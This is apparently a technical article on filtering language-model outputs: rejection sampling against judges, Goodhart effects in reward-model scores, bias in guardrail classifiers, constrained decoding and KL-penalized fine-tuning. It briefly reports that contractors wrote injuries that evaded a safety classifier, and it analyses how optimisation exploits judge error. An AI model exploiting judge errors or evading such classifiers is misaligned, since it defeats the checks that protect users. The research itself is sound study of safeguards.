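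Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the judge's error, and ask what happens to the average of V among outputs with U ≥ t as the threshold t grows without limit.

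If the judge's error X is independent of the true value V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average of V returns to its value in the base model as the threshold rises. A heavy tail means that extreme values become rarer only slowly, so an output can clear a very high threshold on error alone, and a slightly better or worse true value hardly changes its chances. If X is independent and light-tailed enough, and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without bound. Each further unit of error is then so much rarer than the last that outputs with a high true value have a growing advantage.

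Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Starling 7B-alpha's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, which suggests light tails, but the evidence was ambiguous on random strings of tokens. When scores have light tails, their errors usually do too, so the worst case looks unlikely for these models. However, the models are small, and the researchers couldn't search the whole space of texts.

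The independence assumption is the more doubtful one. Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to depend on true value, and they construct a case in which light tails are not enough. An output's true value, V, follows a standard normal distribution. The judge is exact when V lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 inside it. The errors average zero at every value of V, yet at a very high threshold nearly all passing outputs are mediocre ones with large errors. The paper says the average V of passing outputs approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because outputs at the top of the noisy range need the smallest errors to pass, but it is still true that raising the threshold eventually stops improving the average.

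### Choosing a threshold for resampling

Except in such extreme cases, a strict threshold works well for a resampling filter, because the filter can draw again if it wrongly rejects an output, but an output it wrongly accepts reaches the user.

Common methods for setting thresholds don't account for this. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two of them for guardrail classifiers, which screen the inputs and outputs of deployed models. One maximizes the Youden index, the sum of the rates at which the classifier correctly classifies harmful and harmless texts. The other picks the most permissive threshold at which the classifier misses no harmful text in the observed data.

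The Youden index weights both kinds of error equally and does not account for how common bad outputs are. The judge above, which passes 95% of good and 10% of bad outputs, scores higher on it than a stricter judge that passes 70% and 1%. On a prompt with 10% good outputs, however, the filter returns a good output 89% of the time with the stricter judge instead of 51%, though it takes about 13 draws instead of 5. The zero-miss rule suits a filter better, but it guarantees no misses only on the observed data. Even for a threshold fixed in advance, zero misses among 100 harmful texts would be compatible with a true miss rate of 3%.

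*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested how strict a threshold can be before quality suffers. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on fan fiction, generated the next sentence of a story from the previous three. A classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. The researchers chose the strictest threshold at which human raters still found filtered continuations about as good as unfiltered ones. This threshold blocked any continuation that the classifier rated more than about 0.2% likely to introduce an injury.

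Each of four versions of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 snippets that contained an injury, in a labelled set of about 100,000, and rejected 24.5% to 27.8% of the harmless ones. On 5,000 prompts, raters preferred the filtered continuation 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. With two misses and a false-alarm rate of 25%, passing the filter multiplies the odds that a snippet is harmless by roughly 900, compared with 9.5 for the judge in the table. The estimate of 900 has a wide margin of error because it rests on so few misses.

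The classifiers rejected about 25% of random snippets, but 50% to 60% of the continuations proposed during resampling. The most likely reason is that resampling draws once or twice for a quiet scene and many times for a battle, so most of the proposals come from violent prompts.

The low miss rate is an average over ordinary stories, and people who set out to fool the classifier succeeded. Contractors needed 20 minutes on average to write an injury that the first version let through, and 44 minutes for a version trained on earlier attacks. The quality ratings reveal little about proportions, because raters compared one continuation with another and could not have noticed if a filter that throws away a quarter of harmless text had made hospital scenes rarer. Ziegler and colleagues also leave open whether such strict thresholds would work for more open-ended writing.

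### Which good outputs go missing

If false rejections fell evenly on all good outputs, they would only make the filter need more samples. Experiments with toxicity filters gave early evidence that they don't fall evenly. Welbl and colleagues found that their four-attempt filter sharply reduced measured toxicity without reducing fluency. Raters judged 98% of its texts comprehensible, the same as without the filter. The problems were in which texts toxicity classifiers flagged. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's outputs but in 4.1% of those that Perspective API scored above 0.5, so the classifier flagged outputs with that word nearly six times as often as outputs in general. One of the researchers read 50 flagged texts and considered 34% toxic, 32% harmless and the rest unclear.

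Welbl and colleagues also found that the classifier's flags became less reliable as the model improved. After strong detoxification, human raters disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores. Bayes' rule predicts this. If a classifier flags 90% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones, a third of its flags are wrong when 10% of outputs are bad, and 85% are wrong when only 1% are bad. Among the flagged outputs of a model trained on data stripped of toxic text, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

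In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in what they call White-Aligned English, and asked crowdworkers to compare detoxified continuations with ordinary ones. Their filter drew ten continuations and returned the least toxic, so it was best-of-K sampling rather than a threshold. The filter and the three other methods they tested all reduced toxicity, but all did worse on the African-American English prompts, especially at staying on topic. They attribute this to the classifiers' training data, because annotators unfamiliar with the dialect mistake it for toxic speech and much real abuse mentions minorities. A hundred prompts is a small sample, but the explanation applies to any filter that relies on such a classifier.

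Newer judges show similar gaps. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrail models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on sentences from the web. All three flagged sentences that mention transgender people more often than sentences that mention cisgender people. The table also includes Welbl and colleagues' measurements of how often Perspective API gave tweets in the two dialects a score above 0.5. The last column applies the rule for shares to a hypothetical model that writes both kinds of text equally often, assuming that the classifier would treat its outputs like the human texts.

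| Classifier | Group flagged more often | Comparison group | Share of the first group after filtering, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | African-American English, 27.9% | White-Aligned English, 15.4% | 46% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | Transgender mentions, 38.1% | Cisgender mentions, 21.5% | 44% |
| MD-Judge | Transgender mentions, 48.1% | Cisgender mentions, 33.0% | 44% |
| Qwen3Guard | Transgender mentions, 68.3% | Cisgender mentions, 43.6% | 36% |

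The guardrail rates overstate how often guardrails flag ordinary text, because every sentence in that comparison had already set off at least one filter for pretraining data. A gap in flag rates also doesn't prove error, since the sentences may differ in more than whom they mention. For example, Stranisci and colleagues report that Llama-Guard-3 flagged 95.9% of sentences about Central Americans and 26.2% of those about people from other regions. But a blocklist of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, so sexual vocabulary may account for much of the difference.

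Human judgments are better evidence that the guardrails flag too much. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this figure overstates the error rate on typical text. The guardrails also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60, but Llama-Guard-3 scored only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Developers who swap one guardrail for another therefore change the acceptability event and, as a result, the filtered distribution.

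More controlled comparisons keep the content fixed or label the intent. The review *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites an audit in which several language models rated the same sentences as more toxic in African-American English than in Standard American English. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested friendly uses of slurs among members of the targeted group. Llama Guard 3 flagged such uses of two slurs at high rates and assigned them largely the same hazard categories as hostile uses.

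A classifier may also flag dialect merely because its spelling is unusual. To control for this, *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, proposes adding random typos to standard English prompts until a numerical measure of similarity puts them as far from the originals as the dialect versions are. If the filter penalizes dialect more than typos, unfamiliar spelling alone can't be the reason.

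Subject matter can affect false alarms as much as identity does. *Poly-Guard* (2025) measured how often guardrails wrongly flag safe texts in a legal dataset for the California bar. Averaged over twelve risk categories, the rate was 90% for LlamaGuard 2, 60% for the larger version of LlamaGuard 3, 11% for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, and zero for Azure Content Safety. A resampling filter built on LlamaGuard 2 would need about ten draws per answer on such material even if the base model never wrote anything unsafe. Azure's zero doesn't necessarily mean that it judges these texts well, since a classifier that flags nothing also has no false alarms.

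Wrongly accepting outputs also shifts the proportions. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran safety classifiers on 669,280 prompts that asked for misinformation. One classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in Igbo, a language of Nigeria, but often more than 30% to 50% in other languages. The study tested prompts, not model outputs, but if the classifier were equally weak on outputs, a filter using it would let through most misinformation in Igbo while removing a substantial share in other languages.

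### Why the usual loss measure can miss a vanished group

Researchers often check for side effects by measuring loss, the average negative log-probability per token that a model assigns to reference texts. A rise in loss on texts about some group would suggest that the model has got worse at writing about that group. Welbl and colleagues prove that this check barely detects output filtering.

They consider a version of the loop that accepts failing outputs with a tiny probability ε, so that it always ends. Filtering multiplies the probability of any text by at least ε, since an acceptance probability is never below ε and the division by Z only raises the result. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most:

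−(log ε)/n

Welbl and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags every text mentioning female actors. With ε at one in a hundred million and a text of 100 tokens, the bound on the increase in loss is 0.18, compared with an ordinary loss of about 3.4 on their texts about actors. If the base model writes plenty of other acceptable text, such a filter would remove nearly all mentions of actresses from the outputs, yet the loss on texts about them would rise by at most about 5%. The rise is so small because the logarithmic penalty for rejecting a document is averaged over all its tokens, even though the filter removes the whole document. Counting how often a group appears before and after filtering measures the change directly.

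## Can the filtered distribution be generated one token at a time?

The resampling loop checks an output only after the base model has finished it. If an answer goes wrong at its third token, the loop still generates the hundreds that follow before discarding the whole answer. A model that took the condition into account at every token would need only one pass. Such a model exists in principle for every filter, because the chain rule of probability factors any distribution over texts into next-token probabilities, but those probabilities are hard to compute.

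### The next-token rule

The look-ahead value L(u) of an unfinished output u is the probability that the output will be acceptable once the base model completes it. Before the first token, the look-ahead value is the pass rate, Z. For a finished output y, it is b(y), because no tokens remain to be sampled.

All the outputs that begin with u form a group, and L(u) is that group's pass rate. The rule for group shares in the previous section therefore gives the probability that a filtered output begins with u:

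p*(begins with u) = π0(u) × L(u) / Z

Write ut for u followed by the token t. The filtered probability that t comes next is the share of outputs that begin with ut, divided by the share that begin with u. Z cancels, and π0(ut)/π0(u) is the base model's own probability for t:

p*(t | u) = π0(t | u) × L(ut) / L(u)

A token's probability rises or falls with its effect on the chance of an acceptable ending. The new probabilities sum to 1 because L(u) is the average of L(ut) over the base model's next token. When they are multiplied over a whole output, each intermediate look-ahead value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. Only b(y) from the last step and Z from the first remain alongside the base model's probabilities. The product is π0(y) b(y) / Z, so a single pass gives an exact sample from p*.

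The model in the example opens half its replies with "Sure", of which 90% pass the filter, and half with "Well", of which 30% pass, so 60% pass overall. The rule gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.75 and "Well" a probability of 0.5 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.25, which are also their shares of the replies that pass the filter.

### Why blocking forbidden tokens is not enough

Systems that produce code or structured data often use token masking instead. At each step, the mask gives zero probability to every token that cannot lead to an acceptable output, and rescales the rest. Both "Sure" and "Well" can lead to an acceptable reply, so the mask leaves them at 50:50.

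Let m1, m2, …, mn be the total base probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step of an acceptable output y. Masking generates y with probability:

π0(y) / (m1 × m2 × … × mn)

The filter divides the probability of every acceptable output by the same Z, but masking divides it by a number that depends on the earlier tokens. If each reply consists of an opening and one more token, masking divides the probabilities of acceptable "Sure" replies by 0.9 and those of acceptable "Well" replies by 0.3. Each acceptable "Well" reply therefore becomes three times as likely, relative to each acceptable "Sure" reply, as it was in the base model.

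The mask acts too late, as Kim and colleagues show with a filter against the word "malaria". In the filtered distribution, a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something is less likely from its first words, whereas a mask changes nothing until the last word. Lipkin and colleagues describe a limit of five characters per word, under which a model can write "a 30-yr fixed mortg" and then have no sensible way to continue.

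Forcing a required word has the same defect. In a variant of the "amazing" experiment, Kim and colleagues sampled the first 29 of 30 tokens from the base model, then made the last one "amazing" if the word had not yet appeared. Every text met the requirement, but the forward KL from p* was 6.06, almost the same as the base model's 6.1. It stayed high because this sampler gives texts that use the word earlier the same probability as the base model does, while p* makes them 435 times as likely.

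### Learning the look-ahead value

In *FUDGE*, an early method for estimating the missing factor, Yang and Klein (2021) train a classifier on unfinished texts. Every opening of a training text gets the same label, which records whether the full text has the desired attribute. The classifier thus learns to predict from an opening whether the finished text will have the attribute. During generation, the system multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's prediction after that token, then rescales. L(u) is the same for all candidates, so the rescaling accounts for it.

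In Yang and Klein's hardest test, GPT-2 Medium received the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. A line succeeded if it was in iambic pentameter, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for the three requirements on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium itself, which is the right source because the look-ahead value depends on how the base model would continue.

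The method succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a version of the model fine-tuned for the task and 0% for the unmodified model. Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45%, mainly because the automatic checker is narrow. One output shows the effect of the look-ahead. The line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable, and after seven syllables the method chose "pretty", which left one syllable for "clear".

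More than half of the lines still failed. The system cannot guarantee that a line will have the attribute, because its predictions are only estimates and it considers just the 200 most likely tokens at each step. The success rate also doesn't measure closeness to p*, since a method that always wrote the same acceptable line for a given sonnet would score 100%.

### Exact samplers that waste fewer draws

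A sampler can also build up information about dead ends from its own failures. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, keep the resampling loop but record every opening that they know no continuation can rescue. For any unfinished output u, let q(u) be the probability that the base model, continuing from u, avoids all the recorded dead ends. The sampler then uses q in place of the look-ahead value:

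π0(t | u) × q(ut) / q(u)

At first the record is empty and q is 1 everywhere, so the first draw comes from the unmodified base model. As the record grows, q falls towards L but never below it, because an acceptable output has to avoid every dead end.

Sampling with q is the same as conditioning the base model on avoiding the recorded dead ends. No acceptable output begins with a dead end, so acceptable outputs keep their relative probabilities. The loop still checks each finished output and discards the failures the record has not yet ruled out. Parys and colleagues prove that the accepted outputs follow p* exactly and that the pass rate never falls as the record grows.

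The speed depends on how much invalid probability the method can remove after each draw. In the toy grammar, a valid expression is a series of digits joined by plus signs, and the first draw begins with the invalid string "0++". An older adaptive method records only that opening, which removes about 0.09 of the base model's probability. The new method also uses the grammar to find and record the other tokens that were illegal at each step, such as a plus sign at the very start. This removes about 0.64, so the pass rate rises by a factor of 1/0.36, or about 2.8, compared with 1.1 for the older method.

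| Task | Valid outputs wanted | Plain loop | Older adaptive method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XML files for software testing | 100 | over 2,000 draws | over 2,000 draws | 440 draws |
| Molecules | 100 | 793 | 220 | 183 |
| Database queries | 1,034, one per question | 2,126 | 1,435 | 1,146 |

On the database task, queries from the four exact samplers gave the right answer 57.3% to 57.8% of the time. These rates should be similar, since all four sample from the same distribution. Token masking needed only one draw per question but scored 52.5%, so its distortion lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

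The method needs a checker that can tell when an unfinished output can no longer become valid. Grammars allow this, but a toxicity classifier that scores finished texts does not. Without such a checker, the sampler can still record each failed output to avoid drawing it again, but a model writing long prose would rarely repeat one anyway. The gain is also small when the invalid outputs share few openings. On one test that asked for database test scripts, none of the exact samplers obtained 100 valid outputs from the Qwen models within 2,000 draws.

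Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, the method of Lipkin and colleagues, has a similar name but guarantees less. It draws a single token, checks it, and, if it is forbidden, excludes it and draws again from the rest. The token it returns follows the masked distribution exactly, usually after only two or three checks instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. On a pattern-matching task, this cut the time per output from 6.91 seconds to 0.13. But the distribution of whole outputs is distorted in the same way as with masking, so "Sure" and "Well" would still each have a 50% chance.

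Lipkin and colleagues correct this with weights. Multiplying an output's masked probability by m1 × m2 × … × mn gives back π0(y), so this product is the right weight for each output. The sampler has not checked every token and therefore does not know the m's, but it can estimate them. After finding an allowed token, it continues until it finds a second one, without redrawing any forbidden token. If the tokens rejected in the first search had a total probability of ψ, and the two searches together rejected n tokens, the estimate of m is:

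(1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

Suppose one token is allowed and has probability 0.6, and one is forbidden and has probability 0.4. The estimate is then 1 with probability 0.36, 0.5 with probability 0.24 and 0.3 with probability 0.40. Its average is 0.6, the correct value.

A procedure called sequential Monte Carlo extends several unfinished outputs in parallel, duplicating those with high weights and dropping those with low ones. The distribution of its results approaches p* as the number of parallel outputs grows, but is only approximate when that number is small.

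Five parallel outputs were enough to help a great deal on some tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B translated a described goal into a formal planning language, its accuracy rose from 18% without the weights to 53% with them. For JSON documents, accuracy rose from 78% to 90%. The weights made no real difference on molecules or pattern matching. But accuracy doesn't measure how closely the samples match the filtered distribution. Parys and colleagues ran the method with ten parallel outputs on molecules, and its samples diverged from the base model about 1.8 times as much as exact samples did.

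### How small errors in the look-ahead value add up

A learned look-ahead value is never exactly right, and the next-token rule uses it at every step. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show with a simple example how the errors build up. The base model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, each equally likely, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. In the filtered distribution, a and b are therefore equally likely at every position. If the estimated look-ahead value is 10% too high whenever the last letter is a, the next-token rule picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%, instead of 50%.

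This hardly matters for a single letter, but the errors multiply over a whole string. A string of 100 a's becomes about 14,000 times as likely as a string of 100 b's, though p* makes them equally likely. The variation distance from p* is about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 letters and 0.98 for 10,000. Checking whether the finished strings are acceptable would not reveal the problem, because they all are.

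An estimate that lags one token behind can be useless for choosing the next token, because it gives every candidate the same value and the rule then reproduces the base model. But it contains information about the previous token, which a sampler could use if it could go back.

The method of Rohatgi and colleagues does go back. It treats generation as a random walk on a tree whose branches are unfinished outputs. Let L̂ be the estimated look-ahead value. From an unfinished output u, the walk chooses between these moves with probabilities proportional to their weights:

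- add token t: π0(t | u) × L̂(ut)
- delete the last token of u: L̂(u)

(Half the time the walk stays where it is, which makes it converge.) If the estimates are right, the weights for adding a token sum to L(u), so the walk is equally likely to add a token or delete one. If L̂(u) is too high compared with the values that follow, deletion becomes more likely, so the walk tends to leave openings that were overestimated.

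Errors in L̂ for unfinished outputs do not affect the walk's long-run distribution over finished outputs. In the long run, the time the walk spends at a point is proportional to the total weight of that point's connections, where the connection leading into ut has weight π0(ut) × L̂(ut). A finished output y has only one connection. If the final check is exact, that connection has weight π0(y) b(y), which is p*(y) up to the constant Z.

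Suppose a classifier rates the opening "Well" at 0.6 instead of the correct 0.3, and each reply needs one more token after its opening. The next-token rule would then produce "Sure" and "Well" in proportions of 60:40 instead of the correct 75:25. With backtracking, the walk deletes "Well" two times out of three when it reaches it, but deletes "Sure" only half the time. If the walk runs long enough to settle, finished replies have the correct proportions. If it stops at the first finished reply, the proportions are about 69:31.

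Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth and the final check is exact, the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the output's length. The walk may end on an unfinished output and have to start again, which raises the total to roughly the cube of the length, though a refinement brings it back to the square. This is a lot of computation, but the plain loop's computation can grow exponentially with length. The guarantee is weaker if the estimates are accurate only on average. The walk then gives most outputs a probability not much lower than under p*, but it may give others too much.

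For speed, the experiments stopped the walk at the first finished output, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. In one experiment, Qwen-2.5-0.5B generated test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Over 20 repetitions with 1,000 valid test cases each, the error in the distribution of their lengths was 69.75 with backtracking and 92.20 with the next-token rule alone. The mix of data types and the share of distinct test cases were about the same for both. In another experiment, the model had to write a sentence without the letter "e". Instead of training a look-ahead estimate for this task, the researchers assumed a fixed chance of avoiding the letter at each remaining token. GPT-4o-mini still rated the sentences more coherent than those from token masking over a wide range of assumed values.

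### A filtered distribution that no fast model can match

Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, better training cannot in general remove all the errors. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

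The theorem is that for some base model and filter, both computable in polynomial time, no polynomial-time autoregressive model can match the filtered distribution. An autoregressive model computes the probability of each token from the tokens before it, and all standard language models do this in polynomial time.

The proof uses a base model that writes a logical formula followed by a true-or-false value for each variable. One formula might be:

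(x1 or not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x3)

The formula is true for the values 1, 1, 0 and false for 0, 1, 0. The filter accepts an output if its values make its formula true, which is easy to check. Every accepted output therefore begins with a satisfiable formula, one that some choice of values makes true.

Suppose a polynomial-time model matched this filtered distribution. Anyone could then test whether a formula is satisfiable by feeding it to the model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The product would be above zero if the formula is satisfiable and zero if it isn't. This would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, which contradicts the assumption that P ≠ NP. In the next-token rule, the look-ahead value after the formula is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so computing it is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability.

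The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that token-by-token generation is intractable for some filters, but not that a filter for insults or invalid queries is one of them. Kim and colleagues mention some easy cases. If acceptable outputs are those with a required opening, the system can write the opening itself and let the base model continue. If the base model is an n-gram model, which predicts each word from only the last few, standard algorithms can combine it exactly with a rule such as "never use this word". Kim and colleagues know of no such technique for neural language models, even for that simple rule.

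The proof also depends on the difference between zero and a very small probability, so it does not limit how closely a fast model can approximate p*. It applies to computing next-token probabilities, and sampling can still be easy. For example, the plain loop samples from this p* easily if the base model mostly writes short formulas. Random values satisfy a clause of three different variables with probability 7/8, so about half the outputs pass when the formula has five random clauses.

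### Training an approximation and filtering its outputs

GUARD, a framework by Kim and colleagues, combines an approximation with the resampling loop. It first trains a model a' to imitate p*, using a method described in the section on requirements on proportions, and then runs the loop on a' instead of the base model. Failures become less frequent, but the relative probabilities now come from a', so the output distribution, g', is only close to p*.

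Let Z' be the pass rate of a'. The earlier identity KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖p*) − log Z holds for any model and its filtered distribution. Applied to a' and g', with p* as q, it gives:

KL(p*‖a') = KL(p*‖g') − log Z'

The first term on the right measures how far the final outputs are from p*, and the second measures how much resampling is needed. Neither can be negative, so making KL(p*‖a') small limits both. If KL(p*‖a') is 1, the pass rate is at least e^−1, or about 37%, and the final outputs' divergence from p* is at most 1. In the plain loop, a' is the base model π0, so the first term is zero and the second equals KL(p*‖π0).

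They tested GUARD on the "amazing" texts and the joyful endings. The table also gives the average similarity between pairs of outputs, where a lower number means more variety. The last row shows the results of prompting the base model for the required property and filtering its outputs with the loop.

| | "Amazing" texts | Joyful endings |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of the base model | 0.0023 | 0.005 |
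| Pass rate of the trained model | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Average draws per output, before and after training | 435, 2.4 | 200, 3.3 |
| Similarity of outputs from p* | 0.365 | 0.876 |
| Similarity of outputs from GUARD | 0.372 | 0.868 |
| Similarity of outputs from prompting and filtering | 0.488 | 0.956 |

GUARD needs far fewer draws and keeps nearly all the variety, while prompting loses a good deal of it. However, outputs can be similarly varied without having the right probabilities. For the "amazing" texts, KL(p*‖g') was 0.633, far better than the 6.06 of the sampler that forced the word in at the end, but a typical text from p* is still only about half as likely under g' as under p*.

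Training GUARD takes many draws. For the "amazing" texts, the training budget was 800,000 draws, and each output afterwards saves about 433 compared with the plain loop. Counting only draws, GUARD therefore needs fewer in total after roughly 1,850 outputs. A developer who needs fewer outputs than that would do better with the plain loop, which is also exact.

A variant called quasi-rejection sampling can recover some of the lost fidelity by also discarding some acceptable outputs, chiefly those that a' produces too often compared with p*. Kim and colleagues tried it on the "amazing" task with a less accurate a'. Halving the measured divergence took 1.36 times as much computation as GUARD's simple loop, and reducing it to a tenth took almost ten times as much. They measured the divergence only by where "amazing" appeared in the text, so the true divergence may be larger.

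## Is KL-penalized fine-tuning the same update?

GUARD trains a model to imitate the filtered distribution. Developers more often fine-tune with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely, and they add a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the reward depends only on whether an output is acceptable, the ideal result keeps the base model's relative probabilities among acceptable outputs and approaches the filtered distribution as the penalty weakens. If the reward is a graded score, the ideal result changes those relative probabilities and does not approach the filtered distribution.

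### The objective and the distribution that maximizes it

Let r(y) be the reward of output y. A model that maximizes the average reward and nothing else puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues point out that a perfect reward and a perfect search would not prevent this, because any probability on a second-best output lowers the average. The penalty does prevent it. For a model π, the penalized objective is:

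J(π) = (average of r(y) under π) − β × KL(π‖π0)

The coefficient β determines how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the base model. During training, the program samples outputs from π and lowers or raises each reward according to how far π has moved:

r(y) − β log [π(y) / π0(y)]

The penalty therefore lowers an output's reward when the model produces it more often than the base model did. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually works this way, with a reward model supplying r. According to Dymetman, the algorithm that trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has the same objective, with an exact verifier supplying r, although some recent work drops the penalty.

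The distribution that maximizes J is the exponential tilt of the base model:

p_β(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z_β

Here Z_β is the sum of π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof compares an arbitrary model π with the tilt:

log [π(y) / p_β(y)] = log [π(y) / π0(y)] − r(y)/β + log Z_β

Averaging both sides under π turns the left side into KL(π‖p_β) and the first term on the right into KL(π‖π0). Multiplying by β and rearranging gives:

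J(π) = β log Z_β − β KL(π‖p_β)

The first term on the right is the same for every model, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from the trained model to the tilt. This holds whether the search covers all distributions or only those a particular network can represent.

In the five-output example, let the reward be 1 for A, B and C and 0 for D and E, and let β be 0.5. Four candidate models then score as follows.

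| Model | Average reward | KL from base model | Objective J | KL from the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Always A | 1 | 2.30 | −0.15 | 1.74 |
| Filtered distribution | 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Tilt | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0 |

The filtered distribution comes second. It gets the full reward, but at this β the last 12 percentage points of acceptability add more to the penalty than to the reward. At the optimum, every output has the same adjusted reward, 0.72. The tilt produces A more often than the base model does, so A's reward is reduced from 1 by 0.28. It produces D less often, so D's reward is raised from 0 by 0.72.

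### Fine-tuning as variational inference

The tilt has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) in place of the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues build their account of fine-tuning on this resemblance. They introduce an event, "optimality", and define its probability given output y as exp(r(y)), with β set to 1. This is a valid probability only if no reward is above zero. By Bayes' rule, the tilt is then the distribution of outputs given optimality, and Z_β is the probability of optimality.

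A network may be unable to represent this posterior exactly. Variational inference is the standard statistical response to that problem: choose a manageable family of distributions and search it for the member closest to the posterior. Dividing the identity for J by β shows that KL-penalized training does this:

log Z_β = J(π)/β + KL(π‖p_β)

The left side is the log probability of the evidence, which training cannot change. The divergence is never negative, so J(π)/β is at most the left side. Statisticians call such a quantity an evidence lower bound. The gap between the bound and the left side is the divergence between the trained model and the posterior, so raising the bound reduces that divergence.

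The filter fits the same equation if the reward is 0 for acceptable outputs and minus infinity for all others. Then exp(r(y)/β) equals b(y), the probability of the evidence is the pass rate, and the equation becomes the identity used to show that p* is the closest fully acceptable distribution to the base model.

Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of this view is that developers can choose a target distribution and then a method of approximating it. Their example is a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. If b(y) is 0 for outputs that contain a curse and 1 for all others, the target is π0(y) b(y) / Z. (The paper mistakenly swaps the two values of b, which would keep only the outputs with curses.) Fine-tuning approximates the target by variational inference, while the resampling loop samples from it directly. A developer who replaces the loop with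 a fine-tuned model can therefore keep the same target, and any difference in the outputs then comes from the approximation.

They also argue that this kind of fine-tuning succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward. Maximizing reward without the penalty makes models degenerate. Distributional control, the subject of the next section, minimizes a different divergence and gets comparable results, though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

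Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account leaves some observations unexplained. In earlier experiments, the average reward during training rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The tilt gives part of an explanation. If rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilt raises the average reward by

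σ × √(2 KL(p_β‖π0))

whatever the value of β, and no other distribution gains more for the same divergence. What remains unexplained is why a training run, which passes through many models that are not tilts, should follow a similar curve.

### Pass/fail rewards keep the ratios

With rewards of 1 and 0, the tilt multiplies the probability of every acceptable output by e^(1/β)/Z_β and that of every unacceptable output by 1/Z_β. A is 0.45 times as likely as B in the base model and in the tilt, at every β. Only the balance between the two groups changes. If Z is the base model's pass rate, the share of acceptable outputs in the tilt is:

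μ = Z e^(1/β) / (1 − Z + Z e^(1/β))

In the example, Z is 0.50. At β = 0.5, e^(1/β) is about 7.39, so μ is 3.69/4.19, or 88%. The five outputs have probabilities of about 0.18, 0.39, 0.32, 0.06 and 0.06.

The tilt, which is the ideal result of KL-penalized training on a pass/fail reward, is therefore an instance of Jeffrey's rule with group totals of μ and 1 − μ. A resampling loop can also produce the tilt if it returns every acceptable output it draws and returns each unacceptable one with probability e^(−1/β), about 14% at β = 0.5.

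The share of final outputs that are unacceptable depends on both the pass rate and the leak. The last two columns of the table give the share that are acceptable at two pass rates, the one in the example and the one for Kim and colleagues' joyful endings.

| β | Factor for the odds of an acceptable output | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% | 3.6% |
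| 0.2 | 148 | 99.3% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.1% |

Dymetman therefore recommends thinking in terms of μ, since the same β can mean very different things. To get a target with 90% acceptable outputs, β has to be 0.23 for a base model with a pass rate of 0.1 and 0.45 for one with a pass rate of 0.5. A developer can estimate the pass rate from a batch of base-model samples and then solve for β:

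1/β = log [μ / (1 − μ)] + log [(1 − Z) / Z]

The same difficulty arises within one training run, because pass rates differ between prompts. At β = 0.5, the target is 98.5% acceptable for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 but only 45% acceptable for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1.

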